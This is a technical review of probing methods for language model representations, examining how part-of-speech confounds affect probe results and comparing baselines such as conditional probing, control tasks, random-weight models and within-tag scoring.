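Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer variant of BERT, to predict five properties: the 17 Universal Dependencies tags, the finer Penn tags, dependency labels, named entities and sentiment. Their baseline was the model's own context-free word vectors, and they used part of speech only as a label to predict.

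The table shows the results for RoBERTa in bits, calculated from the published entropies. "Best" is the layer with the highest value, and that layer can differ between the two methods.

| Label | Subtraction, best | Subtraction, layer 12 | Conditional, best | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Part of speech (Penn) | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
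| Dependency label | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entity | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Subtraction suggests that the final layer has lost a fifth of the part-of-speech information that the best layer adds, but conditional probing shows a loss of about 4%. The later layers mostly lose information that the word alone provides, while the information they learned from context stays available. ELMo shows a smaller version of the same effect. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning hardly changes the pattern across layers.

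In an earlier study, Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with a baseline that gives each word type one fixed vector. On part of speech, BERT did better than the baseline in fewer than half of their eleven languages. They described their measure as conditional information, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that it involves training a separate probe on each input, which makes it subtraction. The measure may therefore have understated what BERT adds.

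### Part-of-speech tags as the baseline

To apply the method to part of speech, a researcher uses the tags as $B$. With the 17 Universal Dependencies tags and BERT-base, the first probe has 17 inputs, one for each tag, and the second has 785. A window of three tags raises these to 51 and 819. Both probes use the same split and class weights, but the researcher needs to tune the penalty on large weights separately for each, because 785 inputs usually need a stronger penalty than 17.

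A linear probe given both the tag and the vector learns a separate bias for each tag but applies the same weights to the vector for every tag. If a direction in the vectors separates people from objects among nouns but encodes something unrelated among prepositions, the probe still has to weight that direction the same way for both, which can make it less accurate. Adding a hidden layer removes this limit, but the comparison is fair only if the baseline probe has one too.

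*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) is a precedent for choosing the baseline to fit the question. One of its tests uses Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which a captured disc flips to the other player's colour. Earlier probing studies had shown that the model's vectors represent the board. Garg's baseline recorded which player had placed a disc on each square but ignored flips.

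When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe was 76.8% accurate with the baseline alone and 76.7% with the vectors added. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, adding the vectors raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%. A researcher who tried only the first set of labels could have concluded that the model did not keep track of flips. A conditional gain of zero therefore applies only to the labelling scheme and type of probe that were tested.

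Gains from different datasets are also hard to compare, because the baseline leaves more room for improvement in some than in others. Garg divides the gain by this room, which runs from the baseline score (the floor) to the best score that the full input allows (the ceiling):

$$\frac{\text{score with baseline and vectors} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In one experiment, small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies. When Garg made the studies noisier, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the available gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The share that the model recovered stayed at 95%, so the lower conditional gain does not by itself indicate a worse representation.

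In the worked example, tags leave 0.66 bits of uncertainty and the imagined representation removes 0.42 of those bits, or 64%. With real annotations, the ceiling is usually unknown. Setting it to a perfect score understates the share, since no probe can predict the annotators' inconsistencies. The share is also unstable when the floor is high, and the raw scores are then more informative. For probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chatbot's vectors, Garg's text-only floors were between 0.92 and 0.98, and differences of a few points became shares from −117% to 27%.

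Garg also recommends a series of baselines, each containing the one before. For part of speech, the first baseline could use the word's own tag, the second a window of tags, and the third that window plus the word's identity. The model's gain over the baseline will usually shrink at each step, and the size of each drop shows how much of the gain the added information could explain.

### When imperfect tags create a false gain

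Conditional probing controls only for the tags that the researcher supplies. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that controlling for a rough measure of a confound can leave much of its effect in place. In a simulated summer, hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, the spurious correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings.

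Automatic tags have the same problem as these ratings. Suppose a label follows the true part of speech exactly, but a tagger's errors make the tag-only classifier wrong on 4% of tokens. If the model's vectors encode the true part of speech, adding the vectors to the classifier's input can raise accuracy from 96% to nearly 100%, and that gain comes entirely from part of speech. The same thing can happen with error-free tags if the label depends on a grammatical distinction that the tagset doesn't make.

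More data makes this worse, because a larger sample makes any difference easier to detect, including a false one. With weak correlations of 0.2 and very noisy measurements, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 76% for 30,000 observations, instead of the intended 5%. A narrow confidence interval around a small conditional gain does not rule out a false positive. The hand-corrected sample used to check the baseline is more helpful, because a real gain should also appear there.

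### Conditioning each layer on the one before

Hewitt and colleagues compared every layer with the same starting point. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, instead compared each layer $l_i$ with the layer before it, to find where new information first appears:

$$\text{LCP}_i = \text{Acc}([l_i; l_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(l_{i-1})$$

LCP stands for local conditional probing. They also expressed each layer's gain as a share of the model's total positive gains, to compare tasks with different overall accuracy.

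Kunz and Kuhlmann used two part-of-speech tasks, one for words that had their most frequent tag and one for words that did not. If *before* is mostly a preposition in a corpus, for example, its uses as a conjunction or adverb belong to the second task. Tagging these uses correctly requires context, so they expected the part-of-speech information for these words to emerge in deeper layers.

On average across seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, the largest gain came earlier for the less frequent tags (layer 1.3) than for the most frequent ones (layer 2.1), the opposite of the expected order. Layer 1 contributed 35% of the total gain for the less frequent tags and 24% for the most frequent ones. By layer 3, both groups had reached about 76% of their total gain. A second pair of tasks, locating a word's head and its head's head in the sentence tree, mostly followed the expected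 order.

The averages hide large differences between models. For the less frequent tags, layer 1 contributed 52% of the gain in Swedish and 3% in Turkish. The measure also doesn't count information that a layer loses, and it can be misleading if information bypasses a layer, which the transformer's design allows.

The early gains mean that probing a lower layer does not avoid the part-of-speech confound. In most of these models, the first two or three layers already encoded much of what context reveals about a word's class. To find where information beyond part of speech emerges, a researcher could add the tags to both of Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes.

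### Predicting vectors from features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe takes features such as a word's part of speech as input and predicts the model's vector with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They measure the share of variation in the vectors that the prediction fails to explain:

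$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

They then remove one set of features, refit the regression and measure how much this share rises. A rise means the removed features explained something the remaining ones could not.

They applied this to BERT and several speech models, using audiobook recordings and transcripts. The syntactic features were part of speech, dependency label, position in the sentence, and measures of tree depth and sentence length. The lexical features were 100-dimensional static word vectors. In BERT, removing either set increased the unexplained share, so syntax contributed something beyond word identity, at least as these word vectors capture it. Removing the lexical features had the larger effect.

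The comparison between the two sets is less reliable because the lexical set has many more dimensions. In one speech model, reducing the word vectors to 25 dimensions cut their contribution to 57% of its original size. Shen and colleagues also shuffled a set of features between tokens instead of removing it, which keeps the number of inputs the same. This gave almost the same results, so having fewer inputs after removal did not cause the rise.

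The study always removed the syntactic features together, so it does not isolate part of speech. But a researcher could use the method to test a narrative label such as "character". The full feature set would contain part-of-speech tags, word vectors and the label, and the researcher would measure whether removing the label makes BERT's vectors harder to predict.

A very small rise in explained variation would not show whether the vectors encode the concept, because a concept can occupy one direction among 768 and be easy to decode while explaining almost none of the total variation. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, Shen and colleagues found that probes could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although these sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting the vectors.

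### Scoring within each tag

The simplest method is to sort the test tokens by part of speech and score the existing probe separately on nouns, pronouns and so on. A classifier that sees only a word's own tag gives every noun the same prediction, so any success the probe has at telling nouns apart must come from something other than that tag.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the mathematics for a similar confound. The score is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It splits into comparisons within a group and comparisons between groups:

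$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of positive-negative pairs that come from the same group. If a classifier uses only the group, it scores exactly 0.5 within groups, because every comparison is a tie.

Bulut grouped attempts by maths problem. Earlier studies had reported that probes could predict from a model's first few words of reasoning whether it would reach the right answer. Bulut reconstructed one of these probes. Its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, so it had mostly detected which problems were easy.

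With tags as the groups, the invented 1,000-token text gives a similar result. For "character" against everything else, there are 240 positive and 760 negative tokens, which make 182,400 pairs. Only 24,000 of these pairs, or 13%, contain two words with the same tag. A classifier that ranks pronouns first, then nouns, then everything else would score the positive token higher in 99% of the pairs with different tags and score both tokens equally in every pair with the same tag. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.93 even though it cannot distinguish one noun from another.

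AUROC is more useful than accuracy here because a probe trained on all word classes may rank nouns for people above other nouns but still give every noun less than a 50% chance of being "character". AUROC within nouns would measure that ranking, which accuracy would miss. A probe trained only on nouns is an even more sensitive test, because it isn't also fitted to separate nouns from pronouns. Bulut trained a probe specifically on differences within problems and found a small average effect, concentrated in three problems.

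The main drawback of scoring within tags is that it reduces the sample size. AUROC is undefined for a tag whose tokens all fall on one side of the comparison. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), which scores predictions from tissue images within groups of diagnoses, leaves out such groups and weights the rest by size. Doing the same in the invented text would exclude every preposition and verb, 400 of the 1,000 tokens, from the "character" score.

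Small groups can be hard to score even when they contain both classes. In *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026), probes predicted markers of breast cancer. For three markers, AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.40 within the subgroup that the confound affected most. For a fourth, the subgroup had only about five negative patients, and the score could be computed in 8 of 50 random splits.

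The *Pride and Prejudice* data would have the same problem. The test set has 41 "space" tokens. If their tags occur in the same proportions as in the whole dataset, about 18 are adpositions, seven are nouns and four are names. A probe that found five of the seven nouns would have a recall of 0.71, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.36 to 0.92. Cross-validation would help but would still provide only about 23 "space" nouns.

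### Reading the results

The table lists the four most common outcomes, the claim that each supports and what to check before accepting it.

| Result | Claim it supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline matches probe | Part of speech is enough to explain the score | Conditional gain |
| Probe higher overall but not within tags | The vectors separate word classes better than the baseline does | Tagging errors, tagset, class weights |
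| Probe higher within tags | The vectors carry information about the label that the tag lacks | Number of tokens per tag, memorised words, neighbouring tags |
| Baseline low, probe high | Part of speech, as the baseline represents it, cannot explain the score | Strength of the baseline, other shortcuts |

A model may still represent a concept even when the baseline matches the probe. Garg makes this point about the user-attribute probes. The wording of the conversations in the dataset revealed the attributes, so high scores could neither establish nor rule out that the model represented its user. If the conditional gain is also close to zero, the researcher can add that this type of probe found nothing in these vectors beyond the tags.

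Apart from chance variation, a probe that beats a tag lookup table on overall accuracy must also beat it within at least one tag, because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each tag, weighted by the number of tokens. The same is true of macro recall if both classifiers use the same class weights. If a probe seems to beat the table overall but not within any tag, the likely cause is a mismatch, such as a baseline trained on automatic tags and groups based on corrected ones. AUROC does not average in this way, and many studies compare it only with chance, so a result like Bulut's can arise.

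The third outcome supports a claim about specific word classes. The *Pride and Prejudice* probe for the "character" label almost certainly had this outcome, since it must have found most of the characters that are neither pronouns nor names. The "causality" label has only eight test tokens, which is too few to tell.

### The over-control objection

Controlling for part of speech can also remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. This happens when grammatical class belongs to the concept, as with verbs and past tense. It also hides the model's ability to work out a word's class from its context. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on RoBERTa's context-free vectors predicted the 17 tags with 91% accuracy, and one on layer 4 reached almost 98%. A baseline that is given the correct tags already includes that improvement, so the comparison doesn't count it as something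 the model adds.

Conditioning does discard this knowledge, but it doesn't deny that the model has it. The information in tags and vectors together is the sum of two parts:

$$I(Y; T, H) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; H \mid T)$$

where $T$ is the tag and $H$ the vector. Conditional probing reports only the second part. If it is zero, the model may still encode everything in the first part, including how each word functions in its sentence. What changes is the claim, from "the vectors encode characters" to "the vectors encode something about characters that part of speech does not reveal". A study can report both parts and let readers see how much each contributes.

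The researcher should decide which part belongs to the concept before looking at the scores, because the formula doesn't determine this. Being a character does not depend on word class, so the second part is the relevant one for "character". For past tense, the researcher should report the total as the main result and the score among verbs as an additional test, using tags that don't themselves mark tense.

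A second baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in a reference corpus, whatever the sentence, so *before* would always be tagged as a preposition. The gain over this baseline includes any information in the vectors that distinguishes the word's other uses, while the gain over a baseline that uses correct tags excludes it. The difference between the two gains shows how much of the model's contribution comes from working out part of speech from context.

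## What other probing controls catch and miss

Most probing studies that include a control use something other than part-of-speech tags. Some compare the probe with one trained on random vectors, on representations from a model with random weights, or on context-free word vectors. Others retrain the probe on random labels or limit its size. Each control rules out an alternative explanation for a high score, but a researcher whose labels correlate with part of speech needs to know which controls would reveal this confound.

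Researchers have tried most of these controls on part-of-speech tagging, and their results largely show which controls can detect a part-of-speech confound. Suppose a codebook renamed the tags of a tagset "narrative roles". The labels would look like a new concept, but the confound would be complete, and the results would be the same as for tagging. If a probe for part of speech passes a control, a probe for the renamed tags would pass it too, so that control cannot detect the confound.

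### Random vectors

The simplest control, which Bei and colleagues ran, replaces each token's vector with new random numbers. The renamed tags would pass it easily, since a probe can predict them almost perfectly from BERT's vectors but can only guess from noise.

Another version gives each word type one vector, so that every *she* looks the same to the probe. The probe can then memorise that *she* is a "character", but it learns nothing about words missing from its training data. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues found that the uncertainty about an English word's tag was 3.61 bits, and that a probe given only the word's identity reduced this by 82%, to 0.64 bits. This version would therefore flag the renamed tags. But the flag would show only that the words nearly determine the label, and the result would be the same if they did so because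 of their meaning.

### Models with random weights

A stronger control runs the text through the same architecture with random weights. It keeps the words, their order and the way the layers mix them, but removes what the model learned in training.

The result depends heavily on whether the word vectors are also random. On multilingual BERT with random weights, Kuznetsov's probe tagged only 40% of English words correctly. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) kept ELMo's trained context-free word vectors and passed them through an untrained network. A linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy, versus 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. The models and tagsets differ, but trained word vectors probably account for much of the contrast. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) therefore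 includes both versions, one with every parameter random and one that keeps the pretrained word vectors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this control into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The test compares the probe's accuracy on the trained model, $T_{\text{obs}}$, with its accuracy on each of $B$ randomly reinitialised copies:

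$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random copies of BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, no layer did, although every layer scored well above chance. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available from the words and survives a pass through random layers.

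The test protects well against crediting training with something the words supply, but not against a part-of-speech confound, because models also get better at encoding part of speech during training. The renamed tags would pass the test in BERT's middle layers. They would probably pass in other studies too, since *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports considerably lower accuracies for probes of linguistic features on an untrained BERT than on the trained model.

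### Word vectors without context

Context-free vectors can come from the model itself, as in the word-only baseline of Tenney and colleagues, or from a separate system such as fastText.

Pimentel and colleagues define the gain from context as the drop in uncertainty when the probe gets BERT's vector instead of a fixed vector for the word. They used multilingual BERT and chose the best of 50 deep probes for each estimate. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained in six of their eleven languages.

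| Language | No input | Word identity only | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages (English, Korean, Czech, Marathi and Urdu). The largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean. But BERT did better than bare word identity in all eleven, so the result depends on which word-level control is used. FastText has separate vectors for each language and builds them partly from fragments of words, which probably helps in Finnish and Turkish, where word endings reveal a lot about part of speech. On dependency labels, which rely more on context, BERT did better than fastText in every language, by up to 12% of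 the total uncertainty.

Most words have one usual word class, so a probe on context-free vectors would also score high on the renamed tags, which would warn the researcher of a problem. But a context-free vector for *she* also reflects that the word refers to a person, so a high score doesn't show whether the probe uses grammar or meaning. A clear gain from context may mean that the model represents something about the story, or only that it represents whether *before* is a preposition or a conjunction. In either case, the researcher still needs a baseline that uses only part-of-speech tags.

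### No more information than the sentence

Some of the gains were negative, which should be impossible because BERT's vector for a word should be enough to identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of learning to make that identification from limited data. They also make an argument that affects every baseline in probing.

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, so the vectors cannot contain more information about a label $Y$ than the sentence does. Nor do they contain less, provided that no two sentences get the same vectors, because one could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. That proviso is mild, since exact coincidences between lists of real numbers are vanishingly unlikely. It follows that

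$$I(Y; \text{BERT}(S)) = I(Y; S)$$

With a perfect probe, the gain over a control given the word $W$ would be $I(Y; S \mid W)$, the information the sentence $S$ adds about the label $Y$ once the word is known. This depends only on the language and the labels, so it would be the same for any model that preserves all the information in the sentence, including one with random weights. Likewise, a perfect probe's gain over a part-of-speech baseline would be the information the text adds about the label beyond the tags, which depends on the codebook and not on BERT.

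Comparisons with a baseline are therefore informative about a model only because real probes are limited. These comparisons measure how easily a particular kind of probe, with a particular amount of training data, can extract the label. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and say that the field needs a proper definition of it. Conditional probing provides one by restricting the family of decoders. A gain over the part-of-speech baseline means little unless the study also reports the type of probe and the size of the training set.

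### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn the task from its own training labels instead of finding the answer in the vectors. To measure this, they designed tasks that no model could have learned beforehand.

For part-of-speech tagging, they took each word type in the vocabulary and drew one of the 45 Penn tags at random, with common tags drawn more often. *She* might become a determiner and *storm* a preposition. Every occurrence of the word then keeps its random tag, whatever the sentence. The only way to succeed is to recognise the word and remember its tag, so the best possible score is roughly the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the training set. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

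$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their other task was to find each word's head in the sentence tree. In its control version, each word type follows one fixed rule and always attaches either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They trained the probes on the first layer of ELMo with 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. The bilinear probe in the table compares two vectors using a single weight matrix, and the hidden layers have 1,000 units unless the table gives another size.

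| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head of the word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of the word | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Head of the word | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

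Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and its control-task accuracy by 21.6 points. The larger probe is therefore much better at memorising, but a study that used it would report nearly the same part-of-speech accuracy. Using fewer hidden units or penalising large weights helped limit memorisation, but dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably do so.

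Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and the probe uses this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a companion article to the study, notes that the numbers reopen the question of how the layers compare but do not confirm this explanation.

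### High selectivity with a complete confound

If Hewitt and Liang had called the 45 part-of-speech tags "narrative roles", the linear probe in that table would still have had an accuracy of 97.2% and a selectivity of 26.0, which would have looked like good evidence that ELMo encodes narrative roles.

This happens because each word's control label is random and doesn't depend on its word class. *She*, *he* and *they* get unrelated labels, so knowing that a word is a pronoun doesn't help predict its label. A probe that detects word class therefore scores higher on the real task but not on the control task, which makes it more selective.

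In the baseline's worked example, an invented text of 1,000 tokens, a classifier given only part-of-speech tags was 82% accurate on the real labels. On control labels with the same proportions, about 66% of the tokens with each tag would be "other", as long as each tag covers many word types. The classifier would then do no better than always guessing "other", which is about 66% accurate, so its selectivity would be 16 points even though its only input is part of speech.

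Some recent work infers more from high selectivity than is justified. *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of word meaning in language models, ran control tasks for its five probing tasks and used the much lower control scores to defend its probes. Those scores are good evidence against memorisation, but they don't rule out part of speech as a confound.

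Separating words between training and test has the same limitation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word and kept test words out of the training set, which made a control task unnecessary. If the label were tied to word class, such a split would prevent the probe from relying on memorised words but not from using part of speech, because a probe that has learned to recognise nouns will also recognise new ones.

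Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for other reasons. Control tasks give each word a single label, which removes ambiguity, so *love* can be a noun or a verb but not both. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language, and they recommend using the most accurate probe available, whatever its selectivity. The two approaches may be closer than this suggests. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), selectivity and the gain over a word-level control have very similar errors if both use the same measure of uncertainty. However, the observed correlations between the two criteria were weak (0.09 to 0.16).

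The control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the score fell substantially on a model with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, it was higher on the untrained network with trained word vectors (75.7%) than on either trained layer of ELMo. Selectivity can therefore change because of how clearly the vectors identify words.

### Shuffling labels within a word class

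A different choice of random labels would catch the part-of-speech confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced a similar problem with position. They took vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer directly. They then used probes to predict from the vector whether the answer would be correct. Vectors from earlier in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position.

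One control shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but randomized which vectors were labeled successful. The probes' average AUROC on the shuffled labels was 0.55 for one model and 0.53 for the other, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 on the real labels. Chance is 0.5, so position explains very little of the result.

The same method works with tags in place of positions. The researcher shuffles the labels among all tokens with the same tag, separately in the training and test sets, and retrains the probe. Pronouns keep their share of "character" labels, but which pronouns have the label is now random, so the probe can succeed only by detecting word class. For the renamed tags, shuffling changes nothing, because all tokens with the same tag already have the same label. The probe's score would stay the same, and its selectivity would be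 zero.

One advantage of this control over a classifier trained on tags is that the probe and its input stay the same. It still depends on correct tags, and a probe that memorises words would pass it, so it complements the ordinary control task.

### Limits on the size of the probe

Many researchers rely on a small probe instead of a control, reasoning that a weak classifier can only find what the vectors make easy to find. Part of speech is very easy to find, so a small probe can still pick it up. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe to ten dimensions, its control score dropped from 71.2% to 64.0%, but it still tagged 97.0% of words correctly. A probe this small would predict the renamed tags almost as well as a larger one. It might fail to find a concept that is harder to extract, and it would then depend on word class even more than a large probe would.

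Restricting a probe's training data can also produce misleading comparisons. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two words, using either BERT's layer 6 or its context-free layer 0. With up to 1,024 training examples, the layer 0 probes did better. If layer 6 made these relations easy to find, its advantage should have been greatest when training data was scarce. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that probes first learn simple cues, such as the relation between *the* and its noun, which are clearer in context-free vectors.

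In a similar test on ELMo, even the length of the vectors mattered. The context-free vectors did worse than layer 1 at every data size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each vector to a copy of itself, which added no information, the doubled vectors beat layer 1 with up to about 2,000 examples. With all the data, layer 1 was ahead by 13 points.

### Traces of neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann's main objection applies to all of these controls. They trained probes to identify the surrounding words from a single BERT vector, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words. Using the best layers, the probes identified the next word 62% of the time, the previous word 51%, and words two and three positions away 24% and 15%. Using layer 0, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time.

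A probe that receives one vector can access much of the surrounding text. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, that the probe learns its task only from the identity of neighbouring words and not from any linguistic structure in the vectors. They argue that no common baseline can reject it. Random vectors, random labels and context-free vectors contain nothing about the neighbours. A model with random weights does mix in neighbouring words, but the trained model may just preserve them better. They conclude that as long as nobody fully understands the vectors, researchers probably cannot find a baseline that contains everything except the structure in question.

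This is another reason to give the part-of-speech baseline a window of tags, because a probe that can often predict the next word can probably predict its part of speech even more often.

No baseline excludes every alternative, but researchers can test this one by giving the baseline the neighbouring words. A linear probe could receive the context-free vectors of the word and of the three words on either side, in order. If a linear probe on BERT's single vector still does better, the identity of those words is not enough to explain its score, since the baseline had all their vectors and BERT's vector contains only traces of them. BERT must have combined the words in a way that a linear probe cannot, or used information from words further away. None of the baselines that Kunz and Kuhlmann reviewed works like this.

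The result would support the claim that the vectors make the label easier to extract than the nearby words do. Kunz and Kuhlmann could accept this claim, as they recommend treating vectors as collections of features that are more or less helpful for learning a task. The result would still not prove that BERT encodes the intended concept, because a combination of words may happen to predict the label without being that concept.

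Another possible control is to change the test sentences. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) replaced words with invented ones of the same fine-grained part of speech, so that a probe for sentence structure could not rely on familiar words. But the invented words keep the original part of speech by design, so a probe that relies on part of speech would lose little accuracy.

### Two controls in a 2026 study

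Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues combined two of these controls in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They trained probes to predict the 17 Universal Dependencies tags from sparse-autoencoder features of layer 30 of Llama 3 8B. They repeated the training after assigning each word type one random tag, and also trained probes on the model's unprocessed vectors. Macro F1 in the table is the average F1 score across tags, with each tag weighted equally.

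| Input to the probe | Labels | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, layer 30 | Real tags | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse features, layer 30 | Random tag per word type | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Unprocessed vectors, layer 30 | Real tags | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Context-free vectors, layer 0 | Real tags | 0.88 | 0.78 |

(The study's text gives the first macro F1 score as 0.97, but only the 0.78 in its results table fits the gap it reports.)

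Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point drop in accuracy that word identity plays a minor role. The last row suggests otherwise, because layer 0 contains only the token's identity, and a probe on it does as well as one on the sparse features. The two results are compatible. Random tags test how well the probe can memorise arbitrary facts about words, but context-free vectors already place words of the same class near one another, so the probe can tag many words without memorising each one. The control task rules out rote memorisation, but only the layer 0 comparison shows how accurately a probe can tag from the words alone.

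Part of speech was the target in this study, so it could not also be a confound. If the labels had been semantic and correlated with part of speech, neither control would have detected the confound.

### Which control detects which confound

For comparison, the table includes the two controls that use tags. "Partly" means the confound affects the control's result, but the result can't show that the confound is the cause.

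| Control | What it holds fixed | Memorised words | Part of speech | Neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random vector for each token | Labels, vector size, probe | No | No | No |
| One random vector per word type | Word identity | Yes | Partly | No |
| Model with random weights | Words, word order, architecture | Partly | Partly, mainly if it keeps trained word vectors | Partly |
| Context-free word vectors | Word identity and similarity between words | Yes | Partly | No |
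| Control task | Vectors, probe, one label per word type | Yes | No | No |
| No shared words in training and test | Vectors, labels, probe | Yes | No | No |
| Small probe | Vectors, labels | Reduces the risk | No | No |
| Labels shuffled within each tag | Vectors, probe, share of each label within a tag | No | Yes | No |
| Part-of-speech-only baseline | Labels, tags | No | Yes | Only their tags, with a window |

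## What POS-based and other simple baselines have shown about transformers

Few researchers have published scores for classifiers trained only on part-of-speech tags. No probing study of semantic roles, named entities, metaphor or constructions in transformers appears to report such a score, and studies of events have only a rough equivalent. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that used tags for another purpose or compared a model with a different simple baseline.

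### Chunking and events

The clearest tag-only result comes from *The Use of Classifiers in Sequential Inference*, a 2001 paper that predates transformers. It compared classifiers for chunking, the task of finding short phrases such as *the red car* in a sentence. With Penn Treebank tags as its only input, a naive Bayes classifier (a simple method that weighs each input separately) found noun phrases with an F1 score of 90.5. Adding the words raised this to 92.3. For phrases that contain a subject and its verb, the score was 75.4 with tags alone and 78.4 with words added. Tags therefore supplied most of the information this classifier could use.

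For events, the closest equivalent to a part-of-speech-only baseline is the verb-only baseline in *ACL2019-literary-events*, the code Bamman published for *Literary Event Detection* (Sims, Park and Bamman, 2019). Sims, Park and Bamman labelled events in the opening pages of 100 novels. Under their codebook, only verbs, nouns and adjectives can be labelled as events, and only when they refer to specific events that the story presents as actually happening. This excludes *he did not understand* and *dogs bark*. Their best system, a recurrent network trained on BERT's frozen vectors, reached an F1 score of 73.9.

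Suppose that roughly one token in eight is a verb. A rule that labels every verb as an event would then label about 26,300 of the corpus's 210,532 tokens, but only 7,849 tokens are events. Even if every event were a verb, the rule's precision would be only 30% and its F1 about 46. The BERT system must have learned much more than the difference between verbs and other words.

Penn tags would give a stronger baseline because they mark the past tense, in which novels narrate many of their events. Word identity would also help, since Sims and colleagues labelled *said* as an event in 89% of its occurrences but *thought* in only 32%.

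### What tag sequences explain in BERT's vectors

In *From BERT's Point of View*, Schuster and Hegelich (2022) used sequences of tags to predict properties of the vectors themselves. They replaced one word or name in each text with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, so differences between the resulting vectors had to come from the context. Two of their four datasets came from text annotated with word meanings, and the other two came from tweets about climate activism.

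They summarised the vectors by sorting them into two or five clusters and, separately, by finding their first two principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then trained small neural networks to predict these features from one of three inputs: the surrounding words without their order, the surrounding tags in order, or only the position of the hidden word.

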